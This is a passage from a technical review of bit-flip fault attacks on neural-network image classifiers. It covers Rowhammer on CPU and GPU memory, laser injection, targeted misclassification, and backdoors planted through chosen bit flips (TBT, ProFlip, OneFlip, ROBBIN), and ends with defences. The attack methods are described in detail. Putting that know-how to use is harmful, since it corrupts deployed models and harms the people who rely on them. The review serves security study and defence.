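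These counts come from the search alone. The end-to-end demonstration ran on a desktop computer with an Intel i7-3770 processor and DDR3 memory. Yao and colleagues hammered three different chains for VGG16, with 13, 18 and 20 bits. The attacks took 66, 82 and 96 seconds and cut the network's accuracy to between 10.7% and 10.9%. Across all the networks tested, no attack took longer than ten minutes once the attacker had measured the memory and chosen the bits.

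The attacker's program ran on the victim's machine without special privileges. It could read the weight file but not write to it, and the attacker knew all the weights in advance. The machine's DDR3 memory was highly vulnerable to Rowhammer and predated the countermeasures that manufacturers began to build into DDR4 chips.

In tests on four CIFAR-10 networks, having fewer weak memory cells protected only two of them. The attack succeeded against AlexNet and VGG-11 at every density tested. Against VGG16, it failed only with 0.1% of the cells. ResNet-20 still had 15.75% accuracy after the attack with 1% of the cells, and the attack failed with 0.1%.

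ResNet-20 is the smallest of the four, with about 270,000 weights in 66 pages, so the search has the fewest bits to choose from. With 600 weak cells, only about 0.9% of its top bits, or about 2,500, would match a weak cell. A larger network has more top bits, so more of the damaging ones are likely to match. The total number of weights can therefore affect the attack even if two networks are equally sensitive to ideal flips.

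Yao and colleagues got a similar result with a weaker form of hammering that exposed only 3,344 weak cells. The attack lowered AlexNet to its target accuracy with 7 flips and VGG-11 with 6, but it did not lower VGG16 or ResNet-20 that far.

More than 70% of the flips in the chains went from 1 to 0. Yao and colleagues attribute this to the large number of zero weights, which makes the non-zero ones more important. ReLU may also contribute, because clearing a top bit produces a large positive weight, and ReLU does not block its effect.

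After an attack, the network put almost every image in the same class. The images used in the search largely determined that class. When the search used images from only one class, it found 18 flips that made ResNet-20 assign 99.63% of all test images to that class.

### Lasers and microcontrollers

Rowhammer works on DRAM, but many small devices keep a network's weights in flash memory, which retains data without power. In *Evaluation of Parameter-based Attacks against Embedded Neural Networks with Laser Injection*, Dumont, Hector and colleagues (2023) used an infrared laser to attack one such device, an ARM Cortex-M3 microcontroller (a small single-chip computer) with 128 kilobytes of flash. They first milled away the chip's packaging to expose its surface.

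A laser pulse that hits the right spot while the processor reads a weight makes one bit read as 1. If the bit is already 1, nothing changes. The flash memory keeps the correct value, so the attacker has to fire again each time the processor reads the weight. A Rowhammer flip affects every later output until the computer reloads the weights. But the laser was far more predictable, and Dumont and colleagues could repeat their faults perfectly.

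They tested a fully connected network that identifies three species of iris from four measurements of the flower. It has one hidden layer of four neurons, 8-bit weights and an accuracy of 96%. The laser stayed at one position during each test and fired whenever the processor loaded a weight. At the most damaging position, it set five bits, and accuracy fell to 30%, about the level of random guessing.

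The layout of the flash limited the attack. The processor in the experiment stores four 8-bit weights side by side in each 32-bit word. A laser spot at a fixed position reaches the same bit in every word, so it could alter only a quarter of the weights during one classification. A second laser spot let the researchers attack another column of weights at the same time.

The laser is also limited to flipping bits in one direction. It can set a top bit, which turns a positive weight into a large negative one, but it cannot do the reverse. It could not have produced most of the flips in DeepHammer's chains. A large negative weight tends to switch a neuron off, which matters far more in a network with four hidden neurons than in one with dozens of channels per layer. The iris result is therefore weak evidence of how many laser faults a larger image classifier would withstand.

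The faults were real, but the demonstration was partial because Dumont and colleagues acted as security evaluators with full access to the device and added a signal to the victim's program to time the laser. They adapted progressive bit search by using simulations to find the most sensitive bits the laser could set, so an evaluator doesn't have to try every bit on the chip.

Earlier laser attacks had interfered with the program rather than the weights. In *DeepLaser*, Breier, Hou and colleagues (2018) made an 8-bit microcontroller skip instructions while it computed activation functions. *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection* (Hommes, Dankbaar and colleagues, 2026) reports that this attack needed 5 to 15 faults and became less effective as networks grew.

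Hommes and colleagues describe lasers as precise but hard to use outside a laboratory, because the attacker has to open the chip and needs specialised instruments. Electromagnetic pulses and voltage glitches are cheaper and leave the chip intact, but still require physical access. In a 2025 experiment they cite, electromagnetic pulses corrupted the weights stored on a circuit board and lowered a network's accuracy by up to 40%. In a 2026 comparison they also cite, 8-bit integers withstood a single electromagnetic fault better than 16-bit or 32-bit floating-point numbers, as one would expect because integers have no exponent bits.

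### GPUHammer

DeepHammer attacked weights in a computer's main memory. Many networks instead run on a graphics processing unit (GPU), which usually has its own memory. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, presented the first Rowhammer attack on a separate GPU of this kind. They tested three Nvidia models for 30 hours per bank, with four banks on each:

| GPU | Memory type | Bit flips found |
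|---|---|---|
| RTX A6000, in a workstation | GDDR6 | 8 |
| RTX 3080, in a laptop | GDDR6 | 0 |
| A100, in a cloud server | HBM2e | 0 |

GDDR6 is DRAM made for graphics cards, and HBM2e consists of stacked memory chips used in data-centre GPUs. Finding no flips on the other two GPU models does not prove that they are safe, because individual chips vary and the A100's memory has built-in error correction that can hide single flips.

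Eight weak cells are far too few for a chain of flips like DeepHammer's. But a floating-point network may need only one flip, so Lin and colleagues attacked five ImageNet classifiers with half-precision (16-bit) weights. They tried four of the cells that flip from 0 to 1. Because of their positions, two always hit a weight's top exponent bit and the other two a mantissa bit.

For each flip, they placed the network at up to 50 random offsets in memory so that the cell corrupted a different weight each time. The table gives the worst accuracy they recorded. The last column takes the lower of the results for the two mantissa flips:

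| Network | Before | First exponent flip | Second exponent flip | Mantissa flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.66% | 0.10% | 0.10% | 56.64% |
| VGG16 | 72.22% | 0.08% | 0.12% | 72.20% |
| ResNet50 | 80.26% | 0.08% | 0.02% | 80.24% |
| DenseNet161 | 77.20% | 0.08% | 0.08% | 77.20% |
| InceptionV3 | 69.92% | 0.04% | 0.10% | 69.84% |

A single exponent flip lowered every network's accuracy to below 1%, while even the worst mantissa flip lowered it by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The physical experiment confirms the results Hong and colleagues had simulated six years earlier on the same five architectures.

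With the first exponent flip, the average relative accuracy drop from the best attempt so far was about 20% after two of the 50 attempts and above 99% after eight. If nearly half of the weights were vulnerable, as Hong and colleagues found for 32-bit networks, two attempts should usually have found one. The slower start may be chance, since the average covers only five networks. Half precision could also contribute, because flipping its top exponent bit enlarges a weight far less than in the 32-bit format, so very small weights may remain harmless.

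None of the eight flips matched the top exponent bit of a 32-bit weight. A random weak cell has a 1 in 32 chance of being at the right position in a 32-bit number and a 1 in 2 chance of flipping the right way, so eight such cells would include a suitable one only about 12% of the time. The top exponent bit is in the same place in bfloat16 as in half precision, so the two exponent flips would also hit it in a bfloat16 weight, but Lin and colleagues did not test that format.

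The attack was end-to-end in the sense that a real memory fault damaged a network running on a real GPU. It depended on several conditions:

- The attacker and the victim take turns on the same GPU, and their data stay in its memory between turns.
- The GPU's error correction is off.
- The victim's software uses the RAPIDS Memory Manager, which reuses freed memory immediately and so makes it easier to predict where the weights will go. Lin and colleagues left Nvidia's ordinary memory allocator for future work.

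Some cloud services divide a GPU's memory between customers or give each customer a whole GPU. Either arrangement prevents this attack because it keeps the attacker's and the victim's data in separate banks.

Lin and colleagues reported the problem to Nvidia in January 2025 and later to Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Nvidia confirmed it and was still investigating a fix when the researchers wrote their paper. The A6000 already had optional error correction, which stores extra check bits that let the GPU repair a single wrong bit in a small block of data. In the researchers' tests, switching it on slowed machine-learning programs by 3% to 10%. It also uses about 6.5% of the memory. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Nvidia now recommends it as the main defence against Rowhammer on GPUs.

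### GPU Rowhammer in 2026

GPUThor, which three of the four researchers behind it will present together with their new co-author at a conference in November 2026, causes far more flips than GPUHammer. Lin and colleagues tested both attacks on four banks of each of four Nvidia cards, with error correction off:

| GPU | GPUHammer flips | GPUThor flips | GPUThor flips per gigabyte |
|---|---|---|---|
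| A4000 | 23 | 18,192 | 72,768 |
| A4500 | 19 | 18,756 | 75,024 |
| A5000 | 658 | 94,389 | 377,552 |
| A6000 | 22 | 57,247 | 114,488 |

On the same card, the new attack produced between 143 and 2,602 times as many flips as earlier GPU attacks, which is enough to change what an attacker can do. The paper's headline figure of up to 23,500 times as many compares the new attack on an A5000 with the 2025 result on an A6000.

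If the A6000's weak cells are evenly spread over positions and directions, about 900 of the 57,247 would suit the top exponent bit of a 32-bit weight. GPUHammer's failure on 32-bit networks is therefore no longer very reassuring. The cells are also about as dense as in DeepHammer's module, which had about 150,000 per gigabyte, so a search like DeepHammer's would have a similar choice of bits on these GPUs. However, flipping a whole chain would also require precise control over every page.

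All four cards use GDDR6 memory and belong to the Ampere generation, so the results do not show whether newer GPUs or those with HBM are equally vulnerable. Three of the cards were in a cloud service that left error correction off by default and did not let customers switch it on.

Error correction also proved weaker than the 2025 results suggested. The A6000's code can repair one wrong bit in a 16-byte block and detect two, but with three it may miss the error or "repair" the wrong bit. With error correction off, Lin and colleagues found 387 blocks with two flips and 2 with three. They then switched it on for their own A6000 and caused an uncorrectable error about once an hour, each of which made the GPU unusable until a reset.

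They also report an end-to-end attack that gained administrator privileges on the A6000 despite error correction. It altered page tables, the records that determine which memory a program can access. Three other recent attacks, GDDRHammer, GeForge and GPUBreach, had done this only with error correction off. Lin and colleagues told Nvidia about GPUThor in April 2026 and agreed to keep it confidential until 25 August, when the company planned to publish a security notice.

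These page-table attacks could make the search for flippable weight bits unnecessary, although they did not target neural networks. In the version that Lin and colleagues tested without error correction, a corrupted page table gives the attacker read and write access to the GPU's entire memory. The attacker could then overwrite any weight directly, even one stored in cells that are not prone to flipping.

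## 2019 to 2026: sending predictions to a class the attacker chooses

An attacker who can alter weights may prefer a network that still seems to work. If a classifier gives the same answer for every road sign, its operators will notice, but they may overlook a fault that affects only one kind of sign. Hong and colleagues found single flips that relabelled one chosen image in floating-point networks. Researchers then looked for similarly selective flips in quantised networks. Some of the resulting attacks change the answer for one image or one class, and others plant a backdoor that responds to a trigger.

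### An objective with two terms

Progressive bit search (PBS) raises the network's loss. A targeted attack instead lowers a loss that the attacker defines:

L = L_target + λ × L_keep

The attacker computes L_target on the chosen inputs, using the desired class in place of the correct one. This loss falls as the network grows more confident in the desired class. L_keep is the ordinary loss on a sample of other images, so it rises if the flips worsen the network's predictions on them. λ sets how much weight the attacker gives to preserving those predictions.

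The last layer is a convenient place to satisfy both terms, because each class has its own weights there. The score of class c is Σ w_cj a_j plus a bias, where a_j is the output of neuron j in the previous layer. Changing w_cj affects only the score of class c, and only for images that activate neuron j.

Suppose an 8-bit weight connecting a neuron to the target class is stored as −3, and the layer's scale is 0.005. Clearing the top bit changes −3 to 125, which adds 0.64 to the weight. If the neuron's activation is 8 on the attacker's chosen image, the class score rises by 5.12. If its activation is only 0.2 on another image, the score rises by about 0.13, which will rarely change the prediction. The attacker therefore wants neurons that respond strongly to the chosen inputs and weakly to everything else.

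### Moving a whole class

In *T-BFA*, Rakin and five other researchers adapted PBS to this kind of objective. The search works as before, except that each round keeps the flip that lowers the loss most. They tried sending every image to one class, and moving only the images of a single class without regard for the others. A "stealthy" version of the single-class attack adds L_keep, with the same weight as L_target.

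For ImageNet, they chose geese as the target class and hens as the class to move. The table gives averages over three attacks on each 8-bit network:

| Network and original accuracy | Images to be labelled "goose" | Flips | Success rate | Accuracy afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, 69.23% | All | 32.6 | 99.78% | 0.23% |
| | Hens | 16.7 | 100% | 32.13% |
| | Hens, stealthy | 27.3 | 100% | 59.48% |
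| ResNet-34, 75.5% | All | 21 | 99.99% | 0.1% |
| | Hens | 9.3 | 100% | 23.74% |
| | Hens, stealthy | 40.3 | 100% | 58.33% |
| MobileNet-V2, 72.01% | All | 17.3 | 100% | 0.1% |
| | Hens | 13 | 100% | 1.19% |
| | Hens, stealthy | 45.3 | 98.67% | 33.99% |

The success rate here is the share of attacked images that the network labels "goose". Including L_keep preserved far more accuracy, but the attack was still not very stealthy, since ResNet-18 lost almost 10 percentage points and MobileNet-V2 lost 38. Hens make up only 0.1% of the test images, so nearly all of this loss came from other classes. It may have occurred because the sample used for L_keep had only 25 images, which can represent at most 25 of the 999 other classes.

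The success rates for hens are also based on few images, because the researchers used 25 of the 50 hen images in the search and kept the other 25 for the test. If the attack failed on just one image in one of the three runs, the success rate would be the 98.67% given for MobileNet-V2.

On CIFAR-10, the search could use 500 images of the attacked class and 500 others. In ResNet-20, the stealthy attack moved more than 97% of the attacked class to the target class for every pair of classes, but the remaining accuracy ranged from 31.3% to 88.3%, depending on the pair. For VGG-11, success ranged from 93% to 99% and accuracy from 48.3% to 90.1%. The paper's comparison with earlier attacks uses ResNet-20's best accuracy, 88.3%, reached with an average of 12.2 flips.

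In the same comparison, one attack sent all CIFAR-10 images to one class with 4 flips, while untargeted PBS took 28 to bring ResNet-20 down to about 10% accuracy. Both leave the network no better than guessing. The sevenfold difference is probably an overestimate, because the original PBS trials on an 8-bit ResNet-20 took only 7 to 17 flips. Still, targeting one class seems to ruin a network with fewer flips than maximising its loss.

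The researchers also ran the attacks on a computer with the same kind of DDR3 set-up as DeepHammer. Two flips made VGG-11 label 98.6% of one CIFAR-10 class as another, while accuracy fell about 11 points to 80.6%. Eleven flips made MobileNet-V2 label 96.8% of hen images as geese. This second attack did not include L_keep, and accuracy fell to 2.2%.

### Moving one image

In *Targeted Attack against Deep Neural Networks via Flipping Limited Weight Bits*, Bai, Wu and colleagues (2021) narrowed the target to a single image. Their attack, TA-LBF, changes only last-layer weights that belong to the image's correct class or to the attacker's class. In ResNet-18, each class has 512 such weights, so at 8 bits per weight the attack has 8,192 bits to choose from. There are still about 5 × 10^23 ways to choose seven of those bits.

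L_target has a different form here. Let m be the highest score that the intact network gives the image among all classes except the correct one, and let δ be a safety margin. Then

L_target = max(m − s_target + δ, 0) + max(s_correct − m + δ, 0)

where s_target and s_correct are the two scores after the flips. The first part disappears once the attacker's class scores at least m + δ. The second disappears once the correct class scores no more than m − δ. Beyond that point, the attack gains nothing by pushing the scores further apart and can use its remaining flips to lower L_keep. A separate constraint limits the number of changed bits to k.

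PBS would choose these bits one by one. Bai and colleagues instead solve for all of them together, as a binary optimisation problem in which every bit is an unknown that must be 0 or 1. Such problems are hard because gradient methods need quantities that vary smoothly. The researchers replace the 0-or-1 condition with two conditions on ordinary numbers:

- Each of the n unknowns lies between 0 and 1.
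- The squared distances of the unknowns from 1/2 add up to n/4.

No unknown can be further than 1/2 from the midpoint, so the sum reaches n/4 only if every unknown is exactly 0 or 1. The algorithm keeps a separate copy of the solution for each of the two conditions. It repeatedly moves each copy to the nearest point that meets its condition, takes gradient steps on the loss, and increases the penalty for disagreement between the copies. Bai and colleagues say they cannot guarantee that the algorithm converges, because the gradient steps solve their part of the problem only approximately, but it converged well in their experiments.

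Bai and colleagues attacked 1,000 images from each collection, one at a time. On the 8-bit ResNet-18 for ImageNet, every attack succeeded, taking 7.37 flips on average, and accuracy fell only from 69.50% to 69.41%. On the same single-image task, T-BFA took 24.57 flips on average and succeeded for 79.3% of the images. Liu and colleagues' 2017 gradient attack always succeeded but took 18.54 flips on average. VGG was harder to attack, requiring 69.89 flips on average. Bai and colleagues attribute this partly to its greater width.

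On ImageNet, the attack could have caused errors on a large share of the images in the two classes involved and still lowered overall accuracy by only 0.09 points. That loss amounts to about 45 of the 50,000 test images, and the two classes together have only 100. The damage is easier to see on CIFAR-10, where two classes make up a fifth of the images. The attack needed only 5.57 flips on the 8-bit ResNet, but lowered its accuracy from 92.16% to 88.20%.

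Bai and colleagues assume an attacker who can flip any bit precisely. Their flips would be hard to carry out with Rowhammer because they are close together in memory. The 512 weights of a class normally occupy 512 neighbouring bytes, an eighth of a page.

*Versatile Weight Attack via Flipping Limited Bits* (Bai, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to images with a trigger. The extended version jointly optimises which bits to flip and how to change the image.

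### Building the trigger and the flips together

With a backdoor, the attacker controls both factors in the product w_cj a_j, because bit flips can raise the weight w_cj and the trigger can raise the neuron's output a_j. Images without the trigger activate the neuron only weakly, so the altered weight has little effect on them.

Rakin, He and Fan (2019), in *TBT*, were the first to plant such a backdoor in a quantised network after deployment. Their method has three steps:

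1. Compute the gradients of the target class's last-layer weights and select the neurons whose weights have the largest absolute gradients.
2. Keep the network fixed and adjust the pixels of a small square patch until it drives those neurons to an output of 10. This patch is the trigger.
3. Retrain only the selected weights, so that images with the trigger go to the target class and images without it keep their correct class. The bits that differ between the old and new weights are the ones to flip.

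On CIFAR-10, the standard trigger was a 10-by-10-pixel patch, which covers 9.76% of the image. The number of selected neurons determined the size of the attack on ResNet-18, which originally had an accuracy of about 91.9%:

| Weights changed | Flips | Accuracy without the trigger | Triggered images sent to the target class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 37 | 79.54% | 79.70% |
| 24 | 84 | 82.28% | 91.93% |
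| 97 | 413 | 89.09% | 93.23% |
| 188 | 803 | 89.23% | 95.62% |

The paper's abstract highlights the attack with 84 flips, which reduced accuracy by almost 10 points. Keeping the drop below 3 points required 413 flips. The count is high because step 3 searches for good weight values regardless of how many bits must change to reach them. On average, each changed weight needed about four flips, half of its eight bits.

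The target class and the position of the trigger also mattered. The attack sent 80.82% of images to class 6 with the patch in the bottom right corner, and 96.41% with it in the top left. The attack worked poorly on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. VGG-16 classified only 73.81% of triggered images as the target class, and its accuracy on other images fell from 99.56% to 73.87%.

In 2021, *ProFlip*, by Chen, Fu and colleagues, presented a version that needs fewer bit flips. The attack first measures which neurons, when increased, push the network toward the target class. It then designs a trigger to drive these neurons to 10 and make the unmodified network predict the target class as often as possible. After that, it searches for bits to flip.

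The search changes one of the layer's weights or biases at a time. It ranks them by gradient multiplied by how far each can rise within the layer's existing range, because a steep gradient is of little use if the value is already near the maximum. For the top-ranked value, it tests 20 evenly spaced replacements and keeps the best. It repeats this until the network assigns 94% of triggered images to the target class.

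| Images | Network | Values changed | Flips | Accuracy before and after | Success with the trigger alone | Success after the flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 2 | 12 | 93.1%, 90.3% | 50.96% | 97.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-16 | 3 | 16 | 89.7%, 88.1% | 84.63% | 94.8% |
| SVHN | VGG-16 | 5 | 20 | 98.6%, 95.3% | 83.46% | 94.5% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-18 | 3 | 15 | 69%, 67.6% | 44.22% | 94.3% |

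In both VGG-16 networks, the search chose biases in a convolutional layer rather than last-layer weights. Chen and colleagues say TBT did poorly on SVHN because it is restricted to the last layer. Their attack needed about 32 times fewer flips than TBT on average, with similar or better success rates.

The trigger alone, a patch covering about a tenth of the image, already fooled the intact VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 more than 84% of the time, and the 16 flips added only about 10 percentage points. A larger patch can therefore reduce the number of flips needed. When the patch covered 11.82% of the image, three flips in a single weight were enough for ResNet-18. At 6.25%, the attack flipped 42 bits across nine weights and still reached a success rate of only 91.13%.

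### At most one flip per page

Neither attack accounted for which bits real memory can flip. ProFlip's 12 flips on ResNet-18 include five in one weight and the other seven in a second weight. To make those seven flips with Rowhammer, an attacker would need a byte in which seven of the eight cells are weak and flip in the right directions.

Tol, Islam and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models*, calculated how unrealistic such demands are. They found 381,962 flippable cells in 128 megabytes of DDR3 memory, or 0.036% of the total. They then estimated the chance that a given set of bits in one page of weights could all be flipped in at least one page of this memory. The chance was practically 1 for one bit, 0.03 for two and 0.00003 for three.

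Even these estimates are too high, because they assume 34 flippable cells per page when the total works out at about 12, and the simplified formula ignores that only about half of the cells flip in the required direction. With those corrections, an attacker still has a chance of about 0.997 of flipping a chosen bit in a page, but only about 0.001 of flipping a chosen pair. Yao and colleagues had adopted the same limit of one flip per page in DeepHammer.

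TBT fails under this limit because the weights it changes all belong to one class and lie within one page. Tol and colleagues reproduced its planned flips and then kept only those that their memory could supply:

| Network | Planned flips | Success if all occur | Possible flips | Success with those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 44 | 95.43% | 1 | 4.71% |
| ResNet-32, CIFAR-10 | 210 | 89.66% | 1 | 8.42% |
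| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 95 | 88.82% | 1 | 48.12% |
| ResNet-34, ImageNet | 553 | 99.86% | 1 | 0.05% |

Their own method builds the limit into the search. It divides the network's weights into as many groups as there are flips, each at least a page long, and selects the weight with the steepest gradient in each group. It then adjusts the trigger and the selected weights together, using a loss that gives equal importance to triggered and ordinary images.

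A new weight value may differ from the old one in several bits, so the method regularly reduces each change to a single flip of the highest differing bit. For example, changing 1101 to 1010 would take three flips. Flipping only the highest of those bits gives 1001, which changes the number in the same direction. Each reduction makes the loss jump, but further training lowers it again as the other weights and the trigger adapt.

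The attack on ResNet-20 took ten bit flips, each in a different memory page. In the memory experiments, 92.67% of images with the trigger were classified as the target class, and accuracy fell from 91.78% to 89.04%. The predictions from the search alone were 94.62% for triggered images and 91.24% for accuracy. The difference is probably due to the unplanned bits that hammering also flipped, about four in each target page.

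The method scales poorly to large networks. It used 99 flips for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and 1,475 for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, where accuracy still fell from 76.13% to 68.94%. Each flip requires a separate page of weights, placed in a matching page of memory. Kummer and colleagues cite a limit of 24 to 50 precise flips, which would rule out an attack of that size.

### A backdoor from one exponent bit

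In 2025, *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection* introduced OneFlip, which plants a backdoor in a full-precision network with a single bit flip. This is ideal if each page can supply only one flip. OneFlip's algorithm looks for promising individual weights instead of optimising a set of bits.

Exponent arithmetic shows how one bit flip can achieve what took ProFlip 12, and why the top exponent bit would be a poor choice. A last-layer weight of 0.08 has the exponent field 01111011. Flipping its second 0 multiplies the weight by 16, to 1.28. Suppose a trigger drives the neuron to 10, the target value in TBT and ProFlip. The neuron then adds 12.8 to the target class's score instead of 0.8, which may well be enough to outweigh the other classes. If an ordinary image drives the neuron to 0.2, its contribution rises only from 0.016 to 0.256. Flipping the top exponent bit would instead multiply the weight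 by 2^128, so that ordinary image would also be sent to the target class.

Flipping the top exponent bit instead would turn 0.08 into about 2.7 × 10^37. Even an output of 0.001 from the neuron would then add more than 10^34 to the score. The network would assign almost any image that activated the neuron to the target class, with or without the trigger, so the flip would ruin the network rather than backdoor it. Flipping any other exponent bit leaves the weight below 2. One flip can move an 8-bit weight by at most 128 steps, which gives the attacker less freedom.

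Li, Meng and colleagues tested OneFlip on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, German traffic signs and ImageNet. The networks included a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and compares them with one another. On average, 99.6% of triggered images went to the target class, and accuracy on ordinary images fell by only 0.06%. TBT had done about as well on an 8-bit ResNet-18 for ImageNet, sending 99.98% of triggered images to the target class with almost no loss of accuracy, but Chen and colleagues report that this took 568 flips. OneFlip's effect in a real memory page also depends on the other cells that flip with the chosen one.

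### Designing a backdoor for a particular memory chip

In *ROBBIN*, Roy, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how far earlier backdoor attacks carry over between chips. They used 8-gigabyte DDR4 modules from SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung, in which 7.1%, 36.7% and 60.9% of pages, respectively, had at least one flippable cell. On each module they ran OneFlip against 32-bit networks and Don't Knock against 8-bit ones, keeping the trigger size and position the same.

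OneFlip worked well on ResNet-20 with the SK Hynix module, which had the fewest weak cells. Its other results were far below the published averages:

| Memory module | Network | Triggered images sent to the target class | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix | VGG-16 | 77.3% | 93.34%, 75.2% |
| Micron | ResNet-20 | 83.2% | 90.21%, 77.7% |
| Micron | VGG-16 | 85.6% | 93.34%, 52.5% |
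| Samsung | ResNet-20 | 66.7% | 90.21%, 64.2% |
| Samsung | VGG-16 | 70.1% | 93.34%, 66.7% |

Roy and colleagues attribute this to unplanned flips in the same page. In a page of 32-bit weights, a random weak cell has about a 1 in 64 chance of falling on a top exponent bit and flipping it from 0 to 1. With ten extra flips, the chance of at least one such flip is about 15%, and with 100 it is 79%. Tol and colleagues measured six DDR4 chips, whose averages ranged from 2 to 109 flips per page, so this risk varies greatly between chips.

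The density of weak cells cannot be the whole explanation, because VGG-16 kept less accuracy on the Micron module than on the Samsung one. With only one target page, the result may depend heavily on which other cells that page contains. A 4-kilobyte page holds 1,024 32-bit weights regardless of the network's size, which contradicts Roy and colleagues' suggestion that VGG-16 loses more accuracy because each page holds more of a larger network's weights.

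Don't Knock's success rate varied little between chips, though the attack was weaker than its original results suggest. On ResNet-20, it sent 83.1% to 87.0% of triggered images to the target class, depending on the module, and left an average accuracy of 80.4%. On VGG-16, the success rate was about 63% on every module. The small variation is plausible for 8-bit weights, because an unplanned flip can do only limited damage. The evidence that backdoors do not carry over from chip to chip therefore comes mainly from OneFlip.

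The comparison may also put Don't Knock at a disadvantage. Tol and colleagues attacked ResNet-20 with flips in ten pages, but Roy and colleagues hammered 45 to 50 of its 66 pages, which gives unplanned flips many more places to occur. (They also give the flip counts of TBT and ProFlip, 84 and 12, as results for ResNet-20, although both papers obtained them on ResNet-18.)

The ROBBIN attack plans for every bit flip in a memory page. The attacker first records the weak cells in the target memory module, meaning those that flip reliably. For each page of weights, the method scores the available memory pages by summing the estimated effects of all their flips. It then applies all the flips from each of the 20 best candidates to a copy of the network and measures the result. It keeps the memory page that raises the attack's success rate most without pushing accuracy below a set limit, then moves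 to the next page of weights. If no candidate helps, it places that page of weights in memory without weak cells.

ROBBIN sent about 90% of triggered images to the target class on all three modules, for both networks and both number formats. On the 8-bit ResNet-20, it hammered 13 to 16 pages and caused 70 to 86 flips, compared with 100 to 115 for Don't Knock. But the attack also lowered the 8-bit ResNet-20's accuracy from 90.73% to an average of 85.4%. The 32-bit networks ended at about 85%, a loss of about 8 points for VGG-16. An operator who checks accuracy regularly could notice such a drop.

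As with ProFlip, much of the attack's success comes from the trigger. Without any flips, the trigger sent 62% of images to the target class in the 8-bit ResNet-20 and 49% in the 32-bit version, so ROBBIN's flips added about 30 to 40 points. By the same standard, OneFlip's 66.7% on the Samsung module was only about 18 points above the trigger's rate alone.

Roy and colleagues also attacked an 8-bit ResNet-50 for ImageNet. They report a success rate of 97.7% and a fall in accuracy from 88.8% to 84.9%. The starting accuracy is well above the 75.84% that Rakin and colleagues measured for an 8-bit ResNet-50 and the 80.26% that Lin and colleagues measured for a half-precision one. Roy and colleagues may have used a different accuracy measure or an easier set of images, so their result is hard to compare with earlier attacks on ImageNet.

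## 2020 to 2026: defences and how they held up

Storing weights as integers removes the exponent bits, but progressive bit search (PBS) can still ruin an integer network with a dozen flips. Rakin and colleagues tried to train networks to tolerate such flips but failed. Later defences try to make each flip less harmful, find and repair flips, mislead the attacker's search, or stop bits in memory from flipping. Researchers usually report how many more flips an attack needs with the defence. That number can be very different for another attack or an attacker who knows about the defence.

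### Binary weights and piecewise clustering

Progressive bit search (PBS) mostly turns small weights into large ones. In *RADAR*, Li, Rakin and colleagues (2021) ran it 100 times on an 8-bit ResNet-20, with ten flips per run. All 1,000 flips changed a weight's most significant bit, and 844 of them were in weights stored as integers between −32 and 32. In ResNet-18, 913 of the 1,000 flips changed the most significant bit.

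He and colleagues therefore trained networks that have few small weights or none. In a binary-weight network, a single bit determines whether a weight is positive or negative, and its size stays the same. Flipping that bit changes the weight by twice its size. In an 8-bit network, flipping the top bit of a weight stored as 3 gives −125, a change of more than 40 times its size.

Piecewise clustering is a milder version that keeps the 8-bit format. *ZeBRA* (2021) describes it as a penalty added to the loss during training, which pulls a layer's positive weights toward one common value and its negative weights toward another. A histogram of the weights then has two peaks instead of one at zero. Flipping the top bit still changes a weight by 128 steps of the layer's scale, but this error is now smaller relative to the other weights. If the typical weight is 5 steps from zero, the error is about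 25 times the typical weight. If clustering raises the typical weight to 60 steps, the error is only about twice as large.

He and colleagues report that an attacker using PBS needed 19.3 times as many flips on the defended ResNet-20 as on the undefended one, and 480.1 times as many on VGG-11. The VGG-11 figure is uncertain because they give two conflicting averages for the undefended network, 16.4 and 56.6 flips. If they calculated the gain from 16.4, using 56.6 would reduce it to about 139-fold. Some of the gain may also come from removing outlier weights.

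The gains were much smaller against the targeted attacks in *T-BFA*. The table gives the average number of flips for ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10:

| Weights | Accuracy before | All images to one class | One class moved | One class moved, stealthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 91.9% | 5.2 | 4.4 | 3.6 |
| 8-bit, clustered | 91.29% | 5.6 | 3.0 | 8.6 |
| Binary | 88.24% | 35.5 | 17 | 16 |

In every case, at least 97.8% of the attacked images were classified as the attacker's chosen class. Binary weights increased the number of flips needed by a factor of four to seven, but reduced accuracy by 3.7 percentage points. Clustering reduced accuracy by only 0.6 points, but clearly helped against just one of the three attacks. The attacker had full knowledge, since the search ran on the defended weights.

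Bai and colleagues found that clustering raised the number of bit flips needed for all the single-image attacks they tried, but lowered the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 92.16% to 91.01%. Doubling the network's width also helped, but less. Their own attack still succeeded on every image in their 2022 tests despite clustering. *ZeBRA* presents another attack that outperformed PBS against a clustered ResNet-20.

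Binary networks have held up less well against an attack that picks sign bits without a gradient search. *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* (2025) reports that three flips cut the accuracy of a binarised ResNet-18 by 60.71%, five by 90.35% and ten by 96.50%. He and colleagues used a different attack and different networks, so these figures do not refute theirs, but they show that a binary network does not need hundreds of flips under every attack. One possible reason for this vulnerability is that binarisation often leaves the first and last layers at higher precision, as in the LeNet5 that Hong and colleagues tested.

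### Weight reconstruction and range restriction

Also in 2020, Li, Rakin and five co-authors proposed weight reconstruction. The computer recalculates the stored weights in small groups before using them, which spreads the error from a flip over neighbouring weights. In *BARE-AI*, Rahaman, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026) name resource-intensive retraining as one of the method's drawbacks.

Range restriction limits the activations, the numbers that one layer passes to the next, and leaves the weights unchanged. The defender records the range of values that each layer produces on ordinary images. During use, the software replaces any value outside that range with one inside it. Hong and colleagues had tested the same idea in 2019 by capping neuron outputs with ReLU6 and ReLUA.

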